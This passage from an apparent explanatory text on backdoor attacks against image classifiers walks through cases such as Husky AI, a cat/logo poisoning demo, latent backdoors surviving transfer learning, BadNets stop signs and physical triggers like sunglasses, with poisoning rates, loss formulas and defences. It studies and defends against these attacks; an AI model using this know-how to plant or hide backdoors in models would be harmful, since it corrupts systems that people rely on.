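Now the attacker starts again and adds a blank white picture labelled "wolf", as Rehberger did with his white picture. Suppose training stops when the blank picture is back at −4 and the wolf with the ball is at +5. The weight on the white background then has to stay where it was, so the other two features must share the 9 points, and each weight rises by 4.5. A positive score means "husky":

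| Picture | Before | Trained on one picture | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf with ball, white background | −4 | +5 | +5 |
| Blank white picture | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Ordinary wolf, white background | −4 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Ordinary wolf, forest | −4 | −1 | +0.5 |

The second picture fixes the fault it was meant to fix, but the model now calls the ordinary wolf in the forest a husky, because the points it no longer gives to the white background have to go elsewhere. Husky AI is a deep network and doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the example reproduces the trouble with white backgrounds that Rehberger saw first and the general rise in scores that he saw next.

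Training on ordinary wolves as well fixes this. As in the original example, pictures of ordinary wolves hold the weight on the wolf's appearance in place but don't affect the weight for the ball, which ends up with nearly all of the 9 points. Rehberger also concluded that mixing the altered pictures into the original training data seems better in practice than patching the model afterwards.

### Forgetting, and how little data prevents it

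The damage to Husky AI is a case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained only on new data gets worse at what it could do before. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Forgetting in Language Models* with a small network that learns one set of data points and then another. Training on the second set spoils the network's answers on the first. When they add a penalty for changing the old answers, the network learns the new points and keeps the old ones.

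Most of their work is on language models, where forgetting can be total. A small model that learned four exercises with three-digit numbers one after another could no longer do the earlier ones, but it kept those abilities fully when examples of the earlier exercises stayed in the training data. Smaller gradient steps also reduced forgetting, but training then took many more steps. Rehberger might have done less harm with smaller steps, though his two pictures would still have contained no information about what else the model should preserve.

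*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls mixing in old training data the most effective remedy, but adds that this data is rarely available. Marek and colleagues instead have the language model generate text that resembles its own training data. Rehberger's intruder couldn't do that, because a classifier only outputs probabilities. But the intruder could run an image search for huskies and other things, which is how Rehberger got his own pictures.

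A few hundred pictures may be enough to add a backdoor to a finished classifier with little loss of accuracy. In *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) did this to a CIFAR-10 classifier using only 640 of the 50,000 training pictures. With the BadNets method, the trigger worked in 97.6% of cases, and accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.7% to 93.6%. Two variants that also discourage large changes to the weights preserved slightly more accuracy, but the trigger worked less often, in 93% and 95% of cases. The network and task differ from Rehberger's, so the comparison is rough, but Husky AI lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy and this classifier lost about one. This suggests that Husky AI lost so much because extremely few pictures were used, not because the backdoor was added after training.

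Zhang and colleagues then propose an additional term for the loss, which penalises any change in the scores of clean pictures:

penalty = Σ (new score − old score)²

The attacker needs no labels for this, because they have the original model and can look up its scores. Marek and colleagues' penalty uses the same idea, but here the purpose is malicious.

### Cats with a logo

*Building A Simple Neural Network Backdoor*, a blog post by the security company Kudelski Security, shows what can happen when an attacker has the whole training set. The idea came from a story about a skin tumour classifier that had learned to rely on surgical marks, which appeared in many of the photos of malignant tumours. The post describes how to plant such a shortcut on purpose, using the logo of PyTorch, a programming library, instead of surgical marks.

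The dataset contained 25,000 pictures, split evenly between folders called "Cat" and "Dog". The classifier added three new layers to VGG16, a published image network whose weights stayed fixed. It reached about 98% accuracy when trained without a backdoor for five passes through the data.

Kudelski Security pasted the logo onto the middle of 100 pictures from the cat folder, scaled to 30% of each picture's height, and moved them to the dog folder. It also deleted 100 real dog pictures to keep the size of the dog folder constant. It did not change the training code. This is a simple form of dirty-label poisoning, and the poisoning rate was 0.4%.

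Kudelski Security then put the logo on 50 other cat pictures from the internet. The model trained on unaltered pictures classified all 50 as cats. The model trained with 100 altered pictures classified 40 of them as dogs, and the one trained with 500 classified 49 as dogs. Those 500 pictures were 2% of the total. The post says 4%, which is their share of the dog folder. The last picture was still classified as a cat with 1,500 altered pictures in the training data, and as a dog only with 2,000, nearly 9% of the total.

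With 50 test pictures, these rates are imprecise, and 40 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 67% to 89%. The logo's failure on the cat is unsurprising, because adding a logo may not change the classification of a picture that looks very much like a cat, just as adding the tennis ball might not change the classification of a wolf with a low enough score.

Accuracy dropped by one percentage point with 2,000 altered pictures. Kudelski Security couldn't tell whether the alterations caused the drop. It could well have been chance, since the test set was 5% of the data and one point is about a dozen pictures. The measured accuracy also isn't strictly accuracy on clean pictures, because the test set came from the same poisoned folders, but at this poisoning rate the difference is small. If the model was right on 97% of all test pictures and on every picture with a logo, it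 was right on 96.7% of the others.

The contrast with Husky AI fits the earlier arithmetic, since over 10,000 ordinary cat images remained in the cat folder throughout. The fixed VGG16 layers probably helped too. They already respond to many shapes, so the new layers had something like the ready-made ball feature and only needed to give it a weight.

### Dogs with glasses, and a backdoor that is inherited

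In the Kudelski demonstration, the victim uses the poisoned model unchanged. Many developers instead adapt a pre-trained model to their own task and replace its last layer in the process. This may disable an ordinary backdoor, because the label it targets is in the layer being replaced.

Two master's students at the University of Groningen demonstrated a backdoor designed to survive when a model is reused as the basis for another. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates their code to October 2020. They trained MobileNetV2, a compact image network, to distinguish 120 classes of dog, and planted a rule in it that connects dogs wearing glasses with Donald Trump. The dog model has no "Donald Trump" label, so the rule cannot yet produce that label. They then used the dog model as the basis for a second model that recognises Trump, and the second model inherited the rule. Readers can run the models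 in a web browser.

The students used a latent backdoor, a method that *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) had introduced the year before. It exploits the way developers adapt models. They usually copy all layers but the last, freeze the weights of most of the copied layers so they no longer change, and train the rest on new pictures. Each frozen layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the layers after it receive only those numbers.

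The attacker therefore ties the trigger to the numbers instead of to a label. Using some pictures of the future target, say a certain politician, the attacker trains the first model on the sum

loss = label loss + λ × distance

where the distance is between the numbers that a triggered picture produces at a chosen frozen layer and the numbers that the politician's pictures produce there. λ sets how much this counts. Afterwards the attacker puts the original last layer back, and the politician no longer appears among the labels. When a developer later adds that politician as a class, the new last layer learns to recognise the politician by those numbers. A picture with the trigger produces almost the same ones, so the model gives it the same label. The developer has completed the backdoor with entirely clean pictures.

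Yao and colleagues tried this on four tasks. The trigger was a square covering 4% of the picture, and the attacker had at most 50 pictures of the target:

| Task of the adapted model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with the backdoor | Clean accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs | 100% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
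| Irises | 100% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

They describe the accuracy as comparable to that of a clean model, which is fair for three of the tasks, but the face recogniser's error rate was 8.2%, compared with 2.6% for the clean model. With a single picture of the target, the success rate fell to between 47% and 92%, depending on the task.

These figures don't carry over directly to a dog with glasses. Yao and colleagues computed the colours inside their square so that the network would already confuse it with the target as much as possible. When they used random patterns on the traffic signs instead, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. An attacker can't redesign a pair of glasses in this way. But an image network can pick out the shape of glasses more easily than random coloured dots, so glasses may well work better than a random square.

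A latent backdoor also works only if the developer who adapts the model adds the target as a class and leaves the affected layers frozen. Glasses would not trigger the backdoor in a version of the Groningen dog model adapted to recognise flowers, for example. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues tested, only retraining several layers disrupted the backdoor, and this could reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. But a model's publisher normally recommends which layers to freeze, so an attacker who publishes a model can recommend freezing the affected ones.

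### Easy to plant, harder to hide

The demonstrations strongly suggest that planting a backdoor is easy. Rehberger needed two pictures and a few lines of code, Kudelski Security changed the contents of two folders, and the Groningen students did theirs as coursework. Trying it has since become even easier. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2025) presents a web-based playground for planting backdoors, activating them and defending against them.

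None of the three demonstrations tested whether such a backdoor would go unnoticed, and Kudelski Security writes that it aimed to prove a point, not to be stealthy. Abad and colleagues still considered a stealthy attack "far from trivial" in 2023, because its success depends on many settings and researchers had not yet determined which matter most.

Husky AI would have failed the simplest check, which is to measure accuracy on held-out pictures. The intruder would also have had to replace the model file and then restart the web server or wait for a restart. Rehberger says the owner should detect the file's replacement, for instance by comparing the file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint.

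The Kudelski model would have passed the accuracy check, but a modest inspection of its training data would probably have revealed the altered pictures. With 100 alterations, one picture in 125 in the dog folder is a cat with a large logo on it. Someone looking at 300 random pictures from that folder would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one of these cats.

Only people who have the training pictures can make that check. For this reason, Lohn (2021) considers poison in pre-trained models even harder to detect than poison in data sets in *Poison in the Well*, a policy report on the shared resources of machine learning. A publisher may release a model without its training data, or may release a clean data set after training the model on a different one.

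An owner who still has the original model can detect tampering more easily. Rehberger suggests running the deployed model on the same pictures at regular intervals and checking that its scores don't change. This can reveal tampering that doesn't show up in accuracy, because two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, clean accuracy fell by only about one point, but the correlation between the original and altered models' results on individual pictures was 0.70, where 1 would mean identical results. Legitimate retraining also changes individual answers, so the comparison is only informative if nobody was supposed to have changed the model.

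## A stop sign with a sticker: the BadNets experiments

The husky and cat demonstrations were small versions of experiments that Gu and colleagues published in 2017 and extended in 2019. The researchers described the danger of letting someone else train a model, and measured how reliably a backdoor works and how much it reduces accuracy on clean images. In their best-known result, a detector classifies a stop sign with a yellow note on it as a speed-limit sign.

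In the main scenario, a contractor trains a network whose layers the customer has specified. To build in a backdoor, the contractor has to fit a trigger detector into those layers by changing only the weights. Adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first would require extra layers, which the customer would notice. Gu and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on poisoned pictures would produce a backdoor within the specified layers.

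### Handwritten digits

The simplest experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. A network with four layers of weights, trained without a backdoor, got 99.5% of them right. The two backdoor triggers were a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in all the ordinary pictures, so none of them would set off the backdoor by accident.

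In the one-target attack, the trigger made the network read one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 possible pairs with the single-pixel trigger. The backdoored networks misclassified between 0.45% and 0.67% of clean pictures, compared with 0.5% for the honestly trained network. They gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of pictures with the pixel.

In the all-classes attack, the trigger made the network classify each digit as the next one, and 9 as 0. The network failed to do this on 0.56% of the pictures with the trigger, and it misclassified 0.48% of clean pictures.

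The tennis-ball model could not have learned this rule, because the ball adds a fixed number of points to a score. With ten labels, a trigger of this kind would add a fixed number of points to each digit's score. To turn a 3 into a 4, it must add more points to "4" than to "3", and to turn a 4 into a 5, it must add more to "5" than to "4". By the same reasoning, "9" gets the most points of all, so the trigger can't turn a 9 into a 0. The rule requires more than a linear model, because the trigger's effect has to depend on which digit is in the image.

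Gu and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 10%, 33% and 50%. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but increased the error on clean pictures, and 10% was enough for the attack to succeed. In some runs they also had to change training settings, such as the size of the gradient steps, which a contractor can do but someone who only supplies pictures can't.

### American traffic signs

The next experiment used Faster R-CNN, a detector that finds objects in a photo and then classifies each one. Gu and colleagues trained it on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers digitally pasted these onto the signs and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

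| Detector | Clean accuracy, stop signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Clean accuracy, all signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that all three backdoored detectors would pass a validation test, because their overall accuracy is close to that of the honestly trained detector. This is less clear for the detector triggered by the bomb sticker, which got 23.7% of clean speed-limit signs wrong, about twice as many as the honestly trained one. A customer who sets a minimum accuracy for each class might have rejected it.

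In another version, the yellow square made the detector give any sign a random wrong label. Its accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3%. The square also lowered the accuracy of the detector without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covers part of the sign. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the failures, but not all.

Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This showed that a backdoor trained on computer-edited pictures can be triggered by a real object. However, one photo isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and a camera in a moving car would capture the sign from many distances and angles. Later researchers tested physical triggers much more thoroughly, using sunglasses and other everyday objects.

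### Units that respond to the trigger

Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the networks. Each layer of an image network consists of units, each of which produces high values when it detects a particular pattern. In the digit networks, some units in the first layer were dedicated to detecting the trigger.

Nothing in the first layer of the sign detectors specifically detected the sticker. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build up its trigger detector over several layers. In the last of the convolutional layers, which scan the picture for patterns, they found three groups of units that were active only when the sticker was present. Training had produced units similar to the ready-made ball feature in the tennis-ball model.

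This suggests a way to search for backdoors. In the 2017 version, Gu and colleagues propose inspecting the parts of the network that are never active during validation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found a similar pattern in a much larger task. They put a BadNets trigger into a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The channels, or groups of units, that contributed most to the attack contributed little on clean pictures, ranking around the 20th percentile. But an attacker can avoid leaving this sign. Lee and colleagues' own attack relabels ordinary pictures that already share some pattern, and one version of it relied on channels that ranked around the 79th percentile on clean pictures.

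### Retraining on Swedish signs

In the last experiment, a victim downloads the backdoored US detector and adapts it to Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The victim keeps the convolutional layers and trains the three layers after them from scratch, using only clean Swedish pictures.

Gu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the backdoor before publishing the US model. They multiplied the weights and biases that feed the trigger units by a factor k, which made these units respond more strongly.

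| Swedish detector | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US model | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US model | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Strengthened, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Strengthened, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

According to the summary of the 2019 version, the backdoor causes an average drop in accuracy of 25%. This figure fits only the strengthened model with k = 20, which correctly classified 45.1% of signs with the trigger, about 25 points less than the honest model. Without strengthening, the difference was under 9 points. Strengthening also reduced accuracy on clean signs, where the model with k = 20 was 4.4 points worse than the honest one.

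The backdoor survives because the trigger units are in the layers that the victim keeps. Clean training doesn't teach the new layers to ignore these units, for the same reason that photos without a ball had no effect on the weight for the ball. If a trigger unit is inactive on every clean Swedish sign, the weights from that unit stay at their random initial values. When a sticker appears, the unit activates and adds more or less random amounts to the scores.

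This would also explain why the attacker can make the Swedish detector fail but can't choose which class it outputs. The latent backdoor of 2019 removed this restriction by tying the trigger to the features of a chosen future class.

### When the victim retrains more

Freezing the convolutional layers was the best case for the attacker. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that the success rate of the latent backdoor falls from 99% to 0% if the victim fine-tunes all layers.

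Further training on clean pictures can also remove a backdoor from a model whose task stays the same. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) poisoned classifiers and then fine-tuned them on a clean set a quarter of the size of the poisoned one. In a network that sorted flowers into five kinds, fine-tuning cut the success rate of an attack triggered by a black square from 75% to 8%. The highest success rate after fine-tuning was 18%, with a different network. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The forgetting that ruined Husky AI helps the defender here, because the clean pictures reinforce the model's ordinary task but not the backdoor.

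Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reported that ordinary fine-tuning, or a modified version of it, easily mitigated every attack tested. Lee and colleagues later had less success when they fine-tuned backdoored ImageNet classifiers on 1% of the data. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the BadNets trigger from 99.1% to 0.7%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.5% to 52.5%. A faint pattern blended into the whole picture still worked as a trigger 99.9% of the time after fine-tuning.

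A more thorough remedy is distillation, in which a new model is trained to reproduce the old one's answers on clean pictures. The training doesn't include the old model's responses to the trigger, and in the same study the success rates of both triggers fell to about 0.1%. But Lee and colleagues' own attack still worked more than 96% of the time after distillation from the same classifier. That attack uses a pattern that occurs in clean pictures, so the new model learns the false rule too.

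Attackers can also plan for fine-tuning. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on robot-control models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The attack places the backdoor in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoor worked in 95.3% of cases on one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack. Other backdoors, including the one by Jin and colleagues, stay dormant until the victim fine-tunes the model.

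### How two model collections checked their files

To see how a backdoored model might reach a victim, Gu and colleagues examined two popular sources of pre-trained models, the Caffe Model Zoo and the library that comes with the programming framework Keras. A user can check a downloaded file by comparing its hash with the one the publisher lists.

In the 2019 version of the study, 20 of the 27 description pages linked from the Caffe Model Zoo listed no hash. One popular model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of the 25 user comments on that model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect that the publisher had updated the file and forgotten to change the hash, but the lack of comments about the mismatch suggests that hardly anyone was checking. Caffe had a script that downloaded models and checked their hashes, but it failed on 22 of the 27.

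Keras listed a hash for every model, but a bug prevented the download function from comparing it with the file. Gu and colleagues replaced one hash with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway. They reported the bug.

Because of these weaknesses, an attacker who broke into the server that stored a model, or intercepted an unencrypted download, could replace the file with little risk of discovery. A working hash check would catch a file swapped during the download, but it can't help if the publisher is the attacker. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that an attacker could edit the Zoo's public list to add a backdoored model with a valid hash. They recommended that users get models from trusted sources and that collections require digital signatures, which show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since.

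### Limits of the experiments

Later experiments leave little reason to doubt the result, even though the data sets were small and the sign detectors without a backdoor were not very accurate. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, the BadNets attack reduced clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) attacks newer detectors, which search for whatever object the user names. Its backdoor made them label other objects as buses or fail to detect buses. With the smallest trigger, the false labels appeared 75% of the time, and buses went undetected every time.

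The stickers were also plainly visible in the poisoned pictures. But a contractor doesn't have to show those pictures to the customer, and a note stuck on a street sign is not very suspicious.

The most important limit of these experiments is that the attacker controlled the training. According to the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), researchers first carried out backdoor attacks in this setting and later extended them to victims who train or fine-tune a model themselves on poisoned data. An attacker who only supplies data usually can't alter 10% of the training pictures, so the choice of trigger matters more.

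### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored models to find out which triggers work when little of the training data is poisoned. They took pre-trained networks, froze most of the layers and trained the rest on data of which 0.5% to 2% was poisoned. The triggers were squares with sides 4%, 6% or 8% as long as the image's.

Small differences in the square's size had large effects. With one network and a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging the square from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate from 40% to over 90%. With large squares, the poisoning rate hardly mattered.

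No position or colour was best on every dataset. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in the corners than in the middle. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photos in 200 classes, squares in the corners mostly failed and squares in the middle worked. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off-centre. Contrast also matters, since a black square in the black corner of a digit picture gives the network nothing to detect. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's data well may therefore choose a poor position or colour.

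Freezing layers made these attacks harder, because freezing clean layers stops the network from building a trigger detector. AlexNet, an older network, learned almost nothing of the backdoor when only its last layer could change. Freezing had helped the attacker on the Swedish signs because the attacker had trained the frozen layers, and freezing them preserved the trigger detector.

Results also varied widely in the experiments of Truong and colleagues. On one network, a faint wave pattern over the whole picture worked 24% of the time on flowers and 90% on CIFAR-10. Taking the same number of poisoned pictures from every other class instead of just one raised the success rate from 54% to 72% on flowers and from 58% to 97% on CIFAR-10. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the network learning the trigger better when it appears in pictures from many classes, all given the same label.

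A larger trigger can make an attack less effective. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes an attack on models that group pictures without labels. A trigger square 50 pixels wide did more damage than one of 40 or 60 pixels, possibly because a very large square interferes with the content of the picture. Flynn and colleagues found that exaggerating the trigger only during training eventually weakens the attack but improves accuracy on clean pictures, because the model can fit strongly marked pictures with less effect on how it treats the others.

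*RPP* (2026) reports attack success rates above 95% with only 0.3% of the pictures poisoned, on data sets in which some classes are far larger than others. But all the attacks it tested lost effectiveness when the triggers were also very small.

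## Everyday objects as triggers: sunglasses, earrings and tennis balls

To use a pixel pattern as a trigger, an attacker has to edit the image after the camera takes it and before the classifier receives it. A real object requires no editing, since anyone can put on sunglasses or drop a tennis ball in front of a camera. But the attacker loses control over how the trigger looks. A ball's appearance changes with distance and light, whereas a pasted square has the same pixels every time, and other objects may look like a ball.

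The earlier tennis-ball model, in which a typical wolf scores −4 and a ball adds 9 points, shows both difficulties. That example assumed that the ball feature is always 1 when a ball is present. If a distant, blurred ball gives only 0.4, it adds 3.6 points, so the wolf scores −0.4 and the model still classifies it as a wolf. If an orange gives 0.5, a wolf next to an orange scores +0.5, and the model classifies it as a husky even though nobody has attacked the model. A larger weight would make the distant ball work, but it would also make oranges cause more errors.

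Gu and colleagues photographed just one real trigger, the yellow note on a stop sign. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) measured how reliably objects work as triggers in face recognition.

### Seven triggers on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with a phone, indoors and outdoors, against varied backgrounds. They took 535 photos without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven triggers: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The classifier had to tell the ten people apart. The researchers built it from three networks pre-trained on faces, replacing the last layer and fine-tuning the last two.

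The attacker in these experiments can add photos with false labels but has no other influence on training. Each model had one trigger, and the results are averaged across all ten people, with each used in turn as the target class. The table gives the attack success rate at a poisoning rate of 25%, with clean accuracy in brackets. Models without a backdoor had a clean accuracy of 99% to 100%.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
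|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

Wenger and colleagues conclude that every trigger except the earrings succeeds more than 90% of the time with a negligible effect on clean accuracy. The table mostly supports this for VGG16 and for the sunglasses. But the tape fell short of 90% on DenseNet, and with the dots as the trigger, two of the networks misidentified one ordinary photo in ten. The success rates are also slightly inflated because they include photos of the target person. Leaving those photos out would lower the rate for earrings from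 69% to about 66%.

The attack needed a poisoning rate of 15% to 25%. The training set had only about 430 clean photos, so a 25% rate meant adding about 140 poisoned ones. In another test, the attacker controlled 10 of the 75 people in the data, and the target was one of the other 65. Sunglasses, the bandana and the tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the tape 68%. With about 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

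The backdoors also worked with a different camera. Wenger and colleagues filmed volunteers wearing the bandana at a new location, and the model classified 95% of the faces extracted from the video as the target person. The attacker doesn't have to photograph anyone wearing the trigger. When the researchers pasted images of the sunglasses and the bandana onto clean training photos, the real objects activated the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones.

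They also ran a small test on objects, using a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger. The classifier distinguished nine classes, including coffee mugs, running shoes and tennis balls. Once the poisoning rate passed 5% to 10%, the attack success rate and clean accuracy both levelled off at around 90%. This is weaker evidence than the face experiments because the clean photos came from ImageNet, while the researchers took the poisoned ones in their own surroundings. The model could therefore have learned to recognise the surroundings as well as the sticker.

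### Why earrings did worse

The tattoos worked and were about as small as the earrings, so size doesn't explain why the earrings failed. Wenger and colleagues tested whether position does by moving the triggers with image editing and retraining the models. On VGG16, moving the earring to the middle of the face raised its success rate from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses to the neck lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%, and the bandana's fell from 98% to 72%.

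Heat maps supported this, showing that the model with the earring backdoor relied on the middle of the face whether or not the person wore earrings. Its early layers came from a network trained to recognise faces, a task that requires little information from the ears. Fine-tuning only the last layers would not easily make the model more sensitive to them. Freezing clean layers similarly hampered the attacks that Abad and colleagues tested.

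Off-face triggers such as earrings also lowered accuracy on clean photos. The poisoned photos show many different people, all labeled with the target person's name. If the network can barely detect the earrings, it can lower its loss on those photos only by associating ordinary facial features with that name. It then misidentifies people in clean photos as the target too, a pattern Wenger and colleagues found in its mistakes.

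This is why the 85% success rate for earrings on DenseNet is misleading. The same model got 37% of clean photos wrong, often by naming the target person, so many of the attacks would probably have succeeded without earrings. Moving the bandana to the neck had a similar effect on DenseNet, with a 95% success rate and 64% accuracy on clean photos, and no owner would keep a face recogniser that made so many errors.

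### When something else sets off the backdoor

To measure accidental activation, Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers with 26 other accessories, such as hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these accessories set off the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were especially likely to do so.

The same accessories activated the sunglasses backdoor only 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean photos. Those photos were labeled with the correct names, so training corrected the model whenever it treated any pair of glasses as the trigger. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

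An attacker can imitate this effect by adding correctly labelled photos of similar objects. Adding photos of five other bandanas greatly reduced accidental activation but did not eliminate it. Wenger and colleagues conclude that a good trigger has to be distinctive enough to avoid activating by accident and common enough not to attract attention.

Accidental activation makes object triggers easier for a defender to find than pixel triggers. Someone who tests a face recogniser on people in assorted hats and scarves doesn't have to guess the exact trigger. In such a test, the model with the bandana backdoor would have misidentified unusually many people as the same person.

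### Photos that already contain the trigger

Taking thousands of photos is slow and limits researchers to the objects they have at hand. Two years later, in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched public collections for suitable photos instead. If a collection has many photos of guitars, motorcycles and skateboards that also show someone wearing jeans, an attacker can make jeans the trigger by giving those photos a false label, without editing the images.

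To search the collection for triggers, the researchers treated it as a network of objects. Each object is a point, and a line joins two objects that appear in the same photo, labeled with the number of photos they share. An object with strong connections to many others is a promising trigger. The researchers ranked the objects by four standard measures of centrality. The simplest is the number of lines a point has. Another, betweenness, is how often a point lies on the shortest path between two others.

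The next step is to choose which classes to poison. If skateboards and helmets both appear with jeans but also often appear together, the model might connect helmets, rather than jeans, with the target class. The program therefore searches for the largest group of the trigger's neighbours that rarely appear with one another. Finding this group exactly is too slow for big networks, so the program uses a good approximation.

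Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this to ImageNet and to Open Images, a collection whose labels list the objects in each photo. They kept a trigger only if it could be used to poison at least five classes, each with at least 200 clean photos and 50 photos that included the trigger. Many candidates remained. In ImageNet, jeans could be used to poison a group of classes that included Siberian huskies, mopeds and photocopiers, and a chain-link fence could be used to poison tigers, red wolves and pickup trucks. Other triggers were doormats, wheels and chairs.

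They then trained classifiers with a poisoning rate of 20%, mostly on ten classes. For three triggers from Open Images the average results were:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79% | 0% |
| Classes chosen without regard to overlap | 58% | 63% |
| Classes that rarely appear together | 72% | 68% |

Searching for separate classes clearly helps, but the backdoor still lowers clean accuracy by seven points and fails about a third of the time. That is a respectable result for a trigger like "jeans", which covers garments of many cuts and colours, some partly out of the frame. Casper and colleagues later used natural objects that worked less often, but they relabelled a far smaller share of the photos.

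The method selects objects that appear often and with many other things, which is awkward for a real attacker. TrojAI advises that a trigger should be rare in normal use. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues excluded triggers such as "woman" and "human hand" because they would set off the backdoor by accident, but jeans and chairs are also common. Their measure of clean accuracy leaves out photos with the trigger, so it doesn't show how many mistakes an owner would see in everyday use. They developed the method mainly to give researchers data for testing defences, where accidental triggering matters much less. They also warn that the method depends on the collection being labelled accurately, which large public data sets often are not.

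### Teaching the rule with correct labels

All the attacks so far use false labels. In the face experiments, anyone who knew the ten volunteers could have seen other people in the target person's folder. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) therefore asked whether an object can become a trigger when every label is correct. They worked with faces and animals, using a tennis ball, a phone and a book next to cats.

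Adding correctly labelled photos of the target class with the object in them, such as huskies with a tennis ball, is a weak way to create a backdoor because the model already recognises the dog without the ball. A typical husky might score +4, which is a 98.2% probability of "husky". The error in the slope formula is then only 0.018 for a husky with a ball, compared with 0.982 for a wolf with a ball falsely labelled "husky". Fifty of these husky photos together increase the ball's weight about as much as one mislabelled wolf photo.

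The stronger approach is to make faint changes to photos of the target class, calculated so that the network's internal values resemble those for another class with the trigger. A person sees a husky and agrees with the label, but the internal values are much closer to those for a wolf with a ball. The error is therefore large again, and training connects the ball with "husky", even if no ball appears in the training photo. After training, a real ball produces similar internal values, so the network labels the photo "husky".

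In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, the published version of this work, Dao, Doan and Wong connect the attack with data distillation, a technique for finding a few examples that train a model much as a large data set would. The attacker similarly needs a few altered photos with correct labels to change the model's weights as many mislabelled photos of the real object would.

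An attacker who keeps the labels correct has to compute changes to the training images, which requires a network similar to the victim's and pictures of the real object in the scenes where it will later appear. There is less evidence for household objects than for things worn on the face. Dao and colleagues report success rates on animals for the tennis ball but not for the phone or the book, and they measured accidental activation only on faces. It is therefore still unknown how often a similar object, such as an orange, would activate a backdoor meant for the tennis ball.

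### Flowers from an image generator

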